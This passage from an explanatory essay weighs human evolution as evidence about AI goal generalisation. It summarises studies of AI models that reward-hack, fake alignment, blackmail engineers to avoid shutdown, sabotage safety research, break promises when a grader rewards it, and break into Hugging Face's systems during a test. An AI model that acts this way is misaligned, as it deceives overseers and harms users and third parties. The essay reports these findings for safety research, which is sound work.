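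In AI terms, the farmer made an outer alignment mistake. He wanted a productive henhouse but selected for productive individual hens, and the hens met his criterion. He could fix this by changing what he measured, which makes it a more hopeful case than one where the criterion is right but the animal ends up with some other drive.

In an experiment on flour beetles, the selection criterion matched the goal, but the beetles met it in a surprising way. Every 37 days, Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected some sets of populations for large numbers of adults and others for small numbers. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the first kind averaged 178 beetles and the second 20. Some of the small populations had become more cannibalistic,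 whereas someone who hoped for restraint might have expected them to lay fewer eggs.

Selection for small populations had varied effects, though the usual version of the story says only that it produced cannibals. On average, adults in the small populations ate eggs and larvae less often than adults in the unselected ones. But the small populations differed greatly from one another. Some ate more of their young, others took longer to develop, and others were less fertile. Wade attributed this variety to the many ways in which a population can stay small.

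The beetle experiment bears on whether anyone can predict the content of a mismatch. Human evolution happened only once, but the experiment included many runs under the same criterion, and they ended with different solutions. A breeder who knew the criterion could have predicted small populations, but not which ones would be full of cannibals. However, the beetles' solutions were bodily traits and habits, and nobody has shown that goals vary as much between training runs.

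Group selection doesn't always produce a response. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* found none after six rounds of selecting groups of fish for large or small populations. Conditions that favour group selection include small groups of close relatives with little movement between groups. Breeders can create these conditions by keeping animals in cages, but *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* describes them as so rare in nature that most biologists doubt group selection matters much there.

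### Is breeding the better comparison?

In 2026, one critic of the evolution argument proposed that AI training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders control their animals' living conditions and decide which behaviour to favour, as developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. The critic thinks faulting people for not maximising fitness is misleading, like faulting a language model for not maximising its reward in every situation. Since we want AI to behave well towards humans, he would rather ask how well dogs do so, and he finds the answer fairly reassuring.

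He expects developers to do better than breeders, because gradient descent is more precise than waiting for useful mutations and because language models, unlike dog genomes, can represent what people want. He also thinks breeding is in one respect a better comparison than a human lifetime, because nobody can change what the human brain finds rewarding, and some people's brains reward them for bullying and cheating.

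The proposal fixes a defect in the original analogy, because breeders have intentions, like developers and unlike natural selection. The hens show how a breeder's selection criterion can differ from what the breeder intends.

Selective breeding still involves the mechanism that the evolution argument relies on. A breeder favours whichever animals behave well under the test conditions, and the animals inherit the drives that produced that behaviour, like the collie's. Simplicia and her pessimistic opponent Doomimir disagree about how serious this is. Doomimir cites the hens and the beetles as cases where breeding didn't deliver what the breeder wanted. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Her reply works well for the hens, because breeders could have measured the harm to neighbours. It works less well for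 the beetles, because a careful breeder might have foreseen cannibalism as a possibility but couldn't have predicted which populations would adopt it.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich also compare AI development to domestication in *The Selfish Machine?*, but they are answering a different argument. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had claimed that natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies inherit their features. He expects it to favour selfish systems that seek dominance, as it often has in nature. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it produced many docile dogs, because breeders often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

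Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI systems do qualify, because people decide which models to build and release. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

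This is a good answer to the claim that selection must make AI selfish. It does little to weaken the evolution argument, because that argument doesn't predict any particular goal. Even if people fully controlled which models get copied, a model could still have learned a proxy.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. They suspect this objection is circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an AI could have reason to hide any goal that its developers would remove if they saw it, including a proxy it picked up by accident. A fox can't hide its goals in this way, because it doesn't know that anyone is testing it.

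### A modest target and a weak animal

Tameness is easy to test because the experimenter can put a hand in the cage and watch how the fox reacts. That reaction decides whether the fox will breed, and it is nearly the same as the behaviour people want from the fox later. Developers want an AI to give good advice on questions they can't answer themselves and to behave well when nobody is watching, which is harder to test. A closer parallel would be breeding foxes to guard hens unsupervised, and choosing which foxes to breed by counting the hens once a year.

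Breeders have also had some experience with animals strong enough to kill a person, such as large dogs, but never with an animal that could outwit them. Simplicia expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would still be roughly loyal and friendly once they became smarter than us. The 2026 critic adds that breeders would have many generations in which to check and correct the dogs' goals. That seems sensible, but breeders couldn't safely test the last step, because the test would require dogs that could already outwit them.

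The critic allows that dog-like devotion might not be enough. He imagines superintelligent dogs that build a paradise for themselves and fill it with ideal owners who play with them more than any human would. They might ignore the original humans, alter them or kill them. Such dogs would still have every drive that made their ancestors good pets, but the breeders of those ancestors had wanted the humans to be kept.

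## Do trained AI systems generalise as the human case would suggest?

Researchers can train an AI system, change its circumstances and see what it pursues, whereas they can't rerun human evolution. There are three rival predictions. If AI systems resemble people, they will pursue an assortment of proxies for the training objective, as people pursue food, sex and status. They could instead be reward-seeking, which means pursuing the reward or grade itself rather than what their developers wanted it to stand for. This would differ from the human case, since hardly anyone pursues fitness itself. Finally, they could pursue roughly what their developers intended.

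Suppose a company trains a language model to write software, using an automated grader that rewards code users would like. The predictions about how the model will generalise differ once its beliefs or tasks change.

| What the model pursues | If it comes to believe that the grader rewards something users dislike | If it meets an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Mostly carries on as before | Competently pursues things that used to go along with reward |
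| Reward | Switches to what the grader rewards | Looks for whatever would earn a high grade |
| What developers intended | Keeps writing what users want | Does what its developers would want |

As long as the grader rewards exactly what users want, all three models may write the same code, so good scores in training aren't evidence for one prediction over another.

Some failures also resemble the human case more than others. An AI that cheats because its grader rewards cheating is like the farmer's bullying hens, which met a badly chosen criterion. The CoinRun agent is more like people, because it learned a different goal even though its training rewarded the right thing.

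### Which motives does training select?

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of AI system whose motives would lead them to do about as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to be the system that developers deploy. Schemers want the same things, but only as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges have a patchwork of narrower aims, such as making tests pass by any means or telling users what they like to hear. Human motives look most like those of a kludge.

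The essay nevertheless gives a reason to expect reward-seeking in AI. Seeking reward is a simple goal that applies in every task, so training may reinforce it more often than a goal that helps only in some. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and this extra reasoning may weaken if it is never needed. The list doesn't include simply wanting to do what developers want, presumably because a model with that goal would lose reward whenever the grader made a mistake.

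Varied training helps prevent models from learning simple proxies, but it may favour reward-seeking, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment. One commenter credits *Physics of RL*, an online post with a toy mathematical model, with formalising this intuition. The intuition holds only if what an AI system learns in one environment carries over to others.

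*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the theory behind Redwood's essay, concedes that the theory leaves out how an AI might revise its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter most. It also says that culture, more than past selection of behaviour, explains a huge amount of what people want. Experiments are therefore needed to show which of the theory's candidate motives training produces.

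### Small agents with orderly tastes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen, and ran each pair 100 times.

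These agents had never had to choose between objects, so they might have behaved erratically. In fact their choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

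Agents generally preferred objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape influenced their preferences more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal lacked the preferred feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's existing preference for it grew stronger and hindered the agent from developing a preference for the new feature. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

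This fits the first prediction well. The persistence of early tastes also resembles Yudkowsky's account of human desires, in which planning developed on top of older rewards. But the result counts against the claim that nobody can foresee what a system will want, because Brown and Young's simple model predicted an agent's preferences from its training history alone, even for types of training the model hadn't been fitted to. The agents saw only coloured pixels and presumably had no concept of reward, so the result doesn't show whether a more knowledgeable system would seek reward.

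### One bad habit becomes many

Language models have learned far more before anyone rewards them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers later asked the model about unrelated matters, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. They named this emergent misalignment.

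How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

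Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One sentence was about what the writer would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. In the completion from the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, the writer ended the friendship, while in the insecure copy's completion, the writer hunted the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights.

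The broad misbehaviour also appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard it as a product of overtraining that developers can avoid by stopping early. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested other training schedules and found no strong case of a run that behaved better while fitting the training data equally well. Both results could be right, since a model stopped early usually fits the training data slightly less well.

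Threatening people isn't a proxy for writing insecure code in the way that sweetness is a proxy for calories. When a model learned to write the same kind of flawed code for an innocent, educational reason, nothing spread to its other behaviour. This suggests that a model that has read a great deal about people may take undisclosed flaws as the work of a malicious person and come to act more like that person in general. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would answer them afterwards, so part of what generalised was already in the model.

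In human evolution, no ancestral animal began with knowledge of thousands of human characters that selection could make more or less prominent. The experiment also deliberately used bad training data, so it provides little evidence about how a well-chosen objective generalises.

### When cheating spreads

Developers often reward misbehaviour by accident, though they rarely train a model to misbehave deliberately. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes it from other kinds of misalignment because an imperfect reward and enough pressure to increase it can produce reward hacking in an otherwise well-behaved model.

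In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in coding tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking, went on to sabotage safety research and feign agreement with their training. The researchers also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the instructions during training said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but didn't become misaligned more broadly.

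*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The researchers gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They then tested the model in simulated conversations and two invented workplaces, where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. Models given the permissive instructions also learned to cheat, but their misconduct was about as low as that of models that never learned to cheat. The instructions may not work everywhere, because Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from them in another replication.

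Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four runs scoring higher than the other five would be 1 in 126.

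So the model's statements about cheating were a poor guide to how it would generalise. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents couldn't override an existing association between cheating and bad character. In another test, they wrote documents linking cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Models that were given these documents and then learned to cheat did adopt the views.

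*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studied the method in models that learn from written examples, suggests why the instructions may work. If the instructions already give a model a reason to show a trait in training, the model needs to change less to match the examples. It may then learn to show the trait only when something in the context calls for it. Even so, inoculated models very occasionally misbehaved without any such cue.

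The cheating in these experiments resulted from a badly chosen objective, as with the farmer's hens. The blackmail is different because nobody rewarded it. Models that earned the same reward for the same cheating behaved differently in other situations, depending on a sentence or two in their instructions. The reward therefore didn't determine what the models would pursue elsewhere, which is the core of the evolution argument. The remedy has no parallel in natural selection, because animals get no explanation of why a behaviour is favoured.

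### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic studied a failure in its own models that may be a closer match to the human case. In 2025 its researchers had found that models from many companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to find out why the Claude 4 models did this. They considered three explanations:

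- The training in good conduct had accidentally encouraged it.
- It had spread from some other part of training.
- The training in good conduct had never covered situations of this kind.

They think the gap in training coverage largely caused the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas it could act through software tools. Further training with rewards also made the behaviour less common, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused it.

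If they are right, training rewarded good behaviour in the situations it covered, and the models behaved differently in others. Human use of contraception fits the same description. But people fell back on drives that had served fitness, while Claude seems to have fallen back on human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

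They then compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the rate of misconduct in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Millions of tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 | 3% |
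| A larger set with explanations | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Training examples that closely resembled the test helped little until they included reasons. Examples of giving advice were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet they matched the effect of 28 times as much of the more similar data, and also led to better behaviour in a broader automated audit. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document about the character Anthropic wants it to have, misconduct was 19 per cent.

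Training on near-copies of the test was inefficient, and it made the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind persisted through later training with rewards.

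In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed more directly how reasons can determine what a model learns from examples. They first trained one small model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed such preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

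The conversations fitted either value, just as the mazes with red doors fitted two goals. Developers can't always add an example that separates the two, such as a maze with a blue door, but here an explanation separated them instead. Li and colleagues also used documents to teach two larger models why an AI shouldn't put its own survival first, then trained them on simple conversations. Misconduct in dilemmas like Anthropic's fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. With the same amount of data, a standard method that trains on examples with written reasoning reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent respectively, though it could catch up with much more data.

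These are the best results for the third prediction, since the models behaved as intended in situations quite unlike their training. But according to Jose and Stastny, Korbak and colleagues found in 2026 that the effects of such early training often disappear during later training and don't extend to more realistic tests. The dilemmas are also fictional. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published them, so it can't have read about them, but it might still have suspected a test, and a reward-seeking model that thought a grader was watching would also have refused to blackmail anyone.

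### Does the model want the grade?

Separating reward-seeking from good intentions requires changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In one version, they generated thousands of memos, articles and transcripts implying that OpenAI's grader favours one harmless style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two styles swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' styles differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

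The documents had to describe the grader and someone else as wanting opposite things, because models tend to assume that everyone agrees on what they want. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leaders must want that style too. The researchers had trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please on short programming tasks.

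Højmark and colleagues then examined snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant only to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it did.

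| | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

In their coding tests, the researchers compare rates in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because differences in percentage points shrink as rates approach 0 or 100 per cent. On that scale, the effect of changing the model's belief grows from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one. Someone who tested only the version of the late model that expected a reward for honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy.

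Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that someone outside the study had trained to cheat shifted by 86.

This is the most direct evidence for the second prediction, but the o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the finished product would behave. Højmark and colleagues claim only to have measured reward-seeking in the kinds of task they used. They also couldn't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks that training with rewards most probably produces models that pursue only reward in the task at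 hand, but that some may pursue reward beyond it.

Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. Højmark and colleagues report that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about grading in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

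During a test of their abilities in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

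This behaviour is valuable evidence because nobody designed it as a demonstration. Reward-seeking could explain it, but so could a kludge, if training had rewarded a narrower habit of investigating tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The motive matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, a coherent reward-seeker could find new ways to get reward as it became more powerful, whereas a collection of habits suited to the training tasks would probably not lead a system to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

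Redwood Research proposes what it calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cared only about its present reward should accept, even if it knew that its developers would then refuse to deploy it. But such an AI might not believe the offer. And if developers trained it to decline, they might only teach it to distrust such offers, or replace an AI that visibly seeks reward with one whose motives are harder to detect.

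A reward-seeking AI differs from humans because it pursues what training optimised. Samuelson and Swinkels's model of evolved tastes allows for such a goal in a well-informed agent, and language models have a good deal of information about graders. Evidence of reward-seeking is bad news for developers, but it counts against the expectation that AI systems will end up with a variety of proxy goals, as people did.

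### Does friendly behaviour count as evidence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on parables and a comparison with evolution while ignoring how real AI systems behave. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that training didn't include, and rarely catch one plotting against them. Barnett and colleagues think a theory that predicts alien motives should explain this. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they say, nobody can test it.

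The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites real cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude, cheating on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human faults, and so are better evidence for human-like drives than for alien ones. A commenter on their essay doubts that this is reassuring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

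Yudkowsky and Soares had already discounted friendly behaviour, arguing that an AI's claim to be friendly provides little evidence about its motives because developers trained it until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could be equally suspicious of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since that person might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. They say we should dismiss that suspicion unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

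The comparison with the colleague isn't quite fair, because we have long experience of people who bring cookies, and nobody has adjusted the colleague's brain millions of times to make them seem generous. Yudkowsky and Soares also have some reason to treat bad behaviour as more informative than good, since developers were training for the good behaviour. But careless graders reward flattery and cheating, so those two items on their list look like results of badly chosen rewards, which is not what happened in the human case.

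Their reply is also weaker where good behaviour goes beyond what training covered. Training rewarded Claude for helping users think through their dilemmas, and Claude then behaved much better when facing dilemmas of its own. Anyone who says that training selected this behaviour must accept that training on one thing can produce good conduct in quite different situations, which is what the optimists claim.

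The promise-breaking experiment also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion. The late o3 snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and usually broke it when it believed otherwise. It had also broken its promise most of the time before anyone changed its beliefs, so its honesty seems to have depended on expecting a reward for it. *From personas to intentions* argues more generally that how models behave on familiar prompts can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour there. It proposes looking inside models and testing them in situations where the possible motives would lead to different behaviour.

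Testing whether a model seeks reward gets harder as models learn to recognise the tests. In some of Højmark and colleagues' trials, a model noticed that it had to choose between its grader and its users, decided that this was a test, and passed by siding with the users because it thought graders would reward that. Changing a model's beliefs through training, rather than through the prompt, makes this less likely, and the same method could be tried on models that learned from reasons and stories. If they stayed honest even after being trained to believe that the grader preferred lies, it would be much harder to attribute their good behaviour to a wish for good grades.

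## How much can one historical case change an estimate?

The example of human evolution can prove that a mismatch between goals and selection is possible, but a single case gives much less information about how often mismatches happen.

### Counting the human case

Let f be the share of capable learners whose goals diverge from what selection or training favoured. Suppose we start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Our average estimate is then 0.50. We now learn that humans are capable learners whose goals diverged. A divergence is four times as likely if f is 0.8 as if f is 0.2, so we apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, by multiplying the probability of each value by f and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Our average estimate rises to about 0.67.

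This treats humans as a fully relevant case, as if someone had picked them at random from a pool that also contained future AI systems. For a less relevant case, we can choose a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiply by f to the power w instead. The new average is

(1 + w) / (2 + w).

If the human case has a weight of 0.1, ten such cases would move the estimate as far as one fully relevant case.

| Weight of the human case | Average estimate of f | Chance that f is below one half |
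|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 25% |

Even if the human case is given full weight, there is a 90 per cent chance that f lies between 0.22 and 0.97, so the case hardly narrows the range.

The size of the change also depends on the starting estimate. Some people who write about AI risk seem to begin near 0.5, and others much lower. Someone who had already seen eight fully relevant cases without a mismatch would begin at 0.10. The human case would raise this to 0.18 at full weight, and to 0.11 at a tenth of that weight.

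Most people in this dispute accept that humans don't maximise fitness, and they could all accept the arithmetic. What they disagree about is w.

### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope thinks w is practically zero. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he imagines engineers who want to build very strong, reliable cars. None of their prototypes has ever caught fire by itself. Someone warns that larger versions will, because an earlier manufacturer called EVO-Inc. made cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps.

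Pope says that other manufacturers can learn practically nothing from EVO-Inc.'s crashes, since they can easily avoid using landmines as hubcaps. They may still have to stop fuel tanks from igniting in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records would mislead them about how to do it. After reading the records, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing about the fuel. He thinks that once we know why human history went as it did, and that the cause is missing from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration.

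Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this standard would discard most arguments from reference classes (groups of past cases used to estimate a new one), because past cases nearly always differ from the new one in some known way. He also thought that if a company that fitted the landmines had come to dominate the market, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

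Mowshowitz argues mainly from what we might have observed instead. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, in small steps, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, he thinks it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI. If he is right, what we do observe must also count as evidence.

Pope answered that Mowshowitz's alternative world is close to impossible, and that living in it would force him to rebuild nearly all his ideas about how optimisation works. He reads Soares as claiming that human history would almost certainly have gone as it did if optimisation generally tends to produce sharp left turns, and almost certainly would not have otherwise. Pope thinks it would have gone that way in either case.

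Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 20 per cent chance before considering the human record, and thinks the tendency would make the human outcome certain. If the outcome had only a 5 per cent chance without the tendency, the human record raises the estimate to 83 per cent. If the outcome had a 50 per cent chance without it, the estimate rises to 33 per cent. If the outcome was certain even without the tendency, as Pope believes, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

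Pope denies that he is holding evolution to an unusual standard, because most facts are not evidence about each other. He can't learn about North Korea's nuclear programme from the dust on his pillow, for example. He accepts that evolution and AI development have some causes in common, but says that these play different roles in each. One example is the hypothesis that systems trained with rewards simply do what they were trained to do, which he considers false but closer to the truth than most of his critics believe. It implies that little will go wrong with AI, but also that ancient and modern people will behave very differently, because each generation learned from different experiences. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

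In reply, Mowshowitz conceded that he had read Pope's claim more broadly than Pope meant it. He also agreed that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should discuss the causes that made it so and stop citing the outcome. But he thought most people don't find those causes obvious until they have seen the result. In a later comment, Pope still called inferring things about machine learning from evolution only slightly less absurd than inferring things about cheesy humour from dairy products.

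Pope's reasoning is valid, but it takes the weight to zero only for someone who is certain of the cause. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that something peculiar to evolution guaranteed the mismatch between human goals and fitness, and 20 per cent confident that humans are a fully relevant case. The peculiar cause made a mismatch certain, while a fully relevant case had a 50 per cent chance of one under the uniform prior. Seeing the mismatch therefore lowers your 20 per cent to

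(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.11.

Your estimate of f becomes 0.89 × 0.50 + 0.11 × 0.67, which is 0.52. That is about what you would get by counting humans as a tenth of a case.

Eighty per cent may also be too high. EVO-Inc.'s investigators found the landmine, but researchers still disagree about why people want things other than fitness. Some proposed causes, such as the small size of the genome, are absent from AI training, though others, such as a learner misjudging which actions lead to success, may be present.

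### Does the human case add anything?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, accepted the general concern that training leaves open how a system will behave in situations it didn't cover. He asked whether the fact that humans care about things besides their genes gives anyone who already accepts that concern a further reason to worry.

Garfinkel suspected that we would have more reason for alarm if selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. We might then expect gradient descent to produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their weights, and such systems would have an obvious motive to resist correction. It seems backwards to be alarmed by what we observe if the alternative would have been more alarming. He said that this argument felt a little sophistic and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

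The puzzle mostly disappears once we separate how common mismatches are from how dangerous they are. If humans had turned out to want only fitness, a fully relevant case would have lowered the estimate of f from 0.50 to 0.33, so it makes sense that the actual case raises it to 0.67. How dangerous an AI without a mismatch would be is a separate question that depends on how we match biology to AI. Garfinkel matched genes to weights. If we instead match fitness to the training objective, humans wanting only fitness would suggest that AI systems would want only to score well. That would be good if the scores captured what developers want and bad otherwise, so developers couldn't have known whether to worry even from a perfectly clear result in biology.

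One person who replied to Garfinkel agreed that the human case adds little once someone accepts the general argument, mainly because developers are trying to solve the problem and evolution wasn't. The human case might still help against the belief that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the one developers intended, since humans are a counterexample.

Garfinkel wanted people to look at more of human psychology than the failure to maximise fitness. He offered violence as an example. People who attacked others at random probably often failed to pass on their genes, because their neighbours killed them or drove them out. But killing sometimes paid, and high-end estimates imply about one killing for every four of our ancestors. Most people today find it very hard to kill anyone and will accept large costs to avoid it. That aversion has mostly carried over to modern life, with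 some worrying exceptions:

- Strong enough incentives can overcome it.
- A small minority of people hardly feel it.
- It weakens as the method becomes less like those our ancestors had, so a drone strike is easier than a blow with a rock.

Garfinkel gave human evolution a B-minus as evidence that rewarding non-violent behaviour would produce non-violent AI. The person who replied to him found this evidence only slightly reassuring and would rather study such questions in language models, because researchers know far more about a model's training data than about the lives of early humans.

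The lesson people draw from human evolution depends heavily on which trait they pick. Contraception suggests that learned goals generalise poorly, while the aversion to killing suggests they generalise fairly well. But we can't count these as two separate cases, because both come from the same evolutionary history.

A similar problem affects the comparison with lifetime learning. Its supporters point out that the species evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each formed their own values. If the results for any two people have a correlation r, then n people are worth only

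n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the whole of humanity is worth two cases, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is worth ten. People have very similar brains and grow up among other people, so the correlation may well be high when the question is how minds in general turn out.

### When better evidence arrives

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 essay by the blogger peralice, argues that the weight given to the evolution precedent hardly matters any more. The essay compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars have killed or injured fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for a guess about the next war. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million casualties, because there are estimates for that particular war, and even poor ones are far better than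 an average over other wars.

Peralice thinks that broad analogies may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005. Researchers can now train AI systems and see how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Peralice accepts that the human case shows a mismatch is possible, but claims that nobody can learn much more from the comparison.

This example uses invented numbers to show when direct evidence leaves the human case with little effect on the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts from the uniform prior, and researchers have run 20 independent experiments on trained AI systems and found a mismatch in eight. In the second row, each experiment counts as only a twentieth of a case.

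| | Experiments alone | With humans as a tenth of a case | With humans as a full case |
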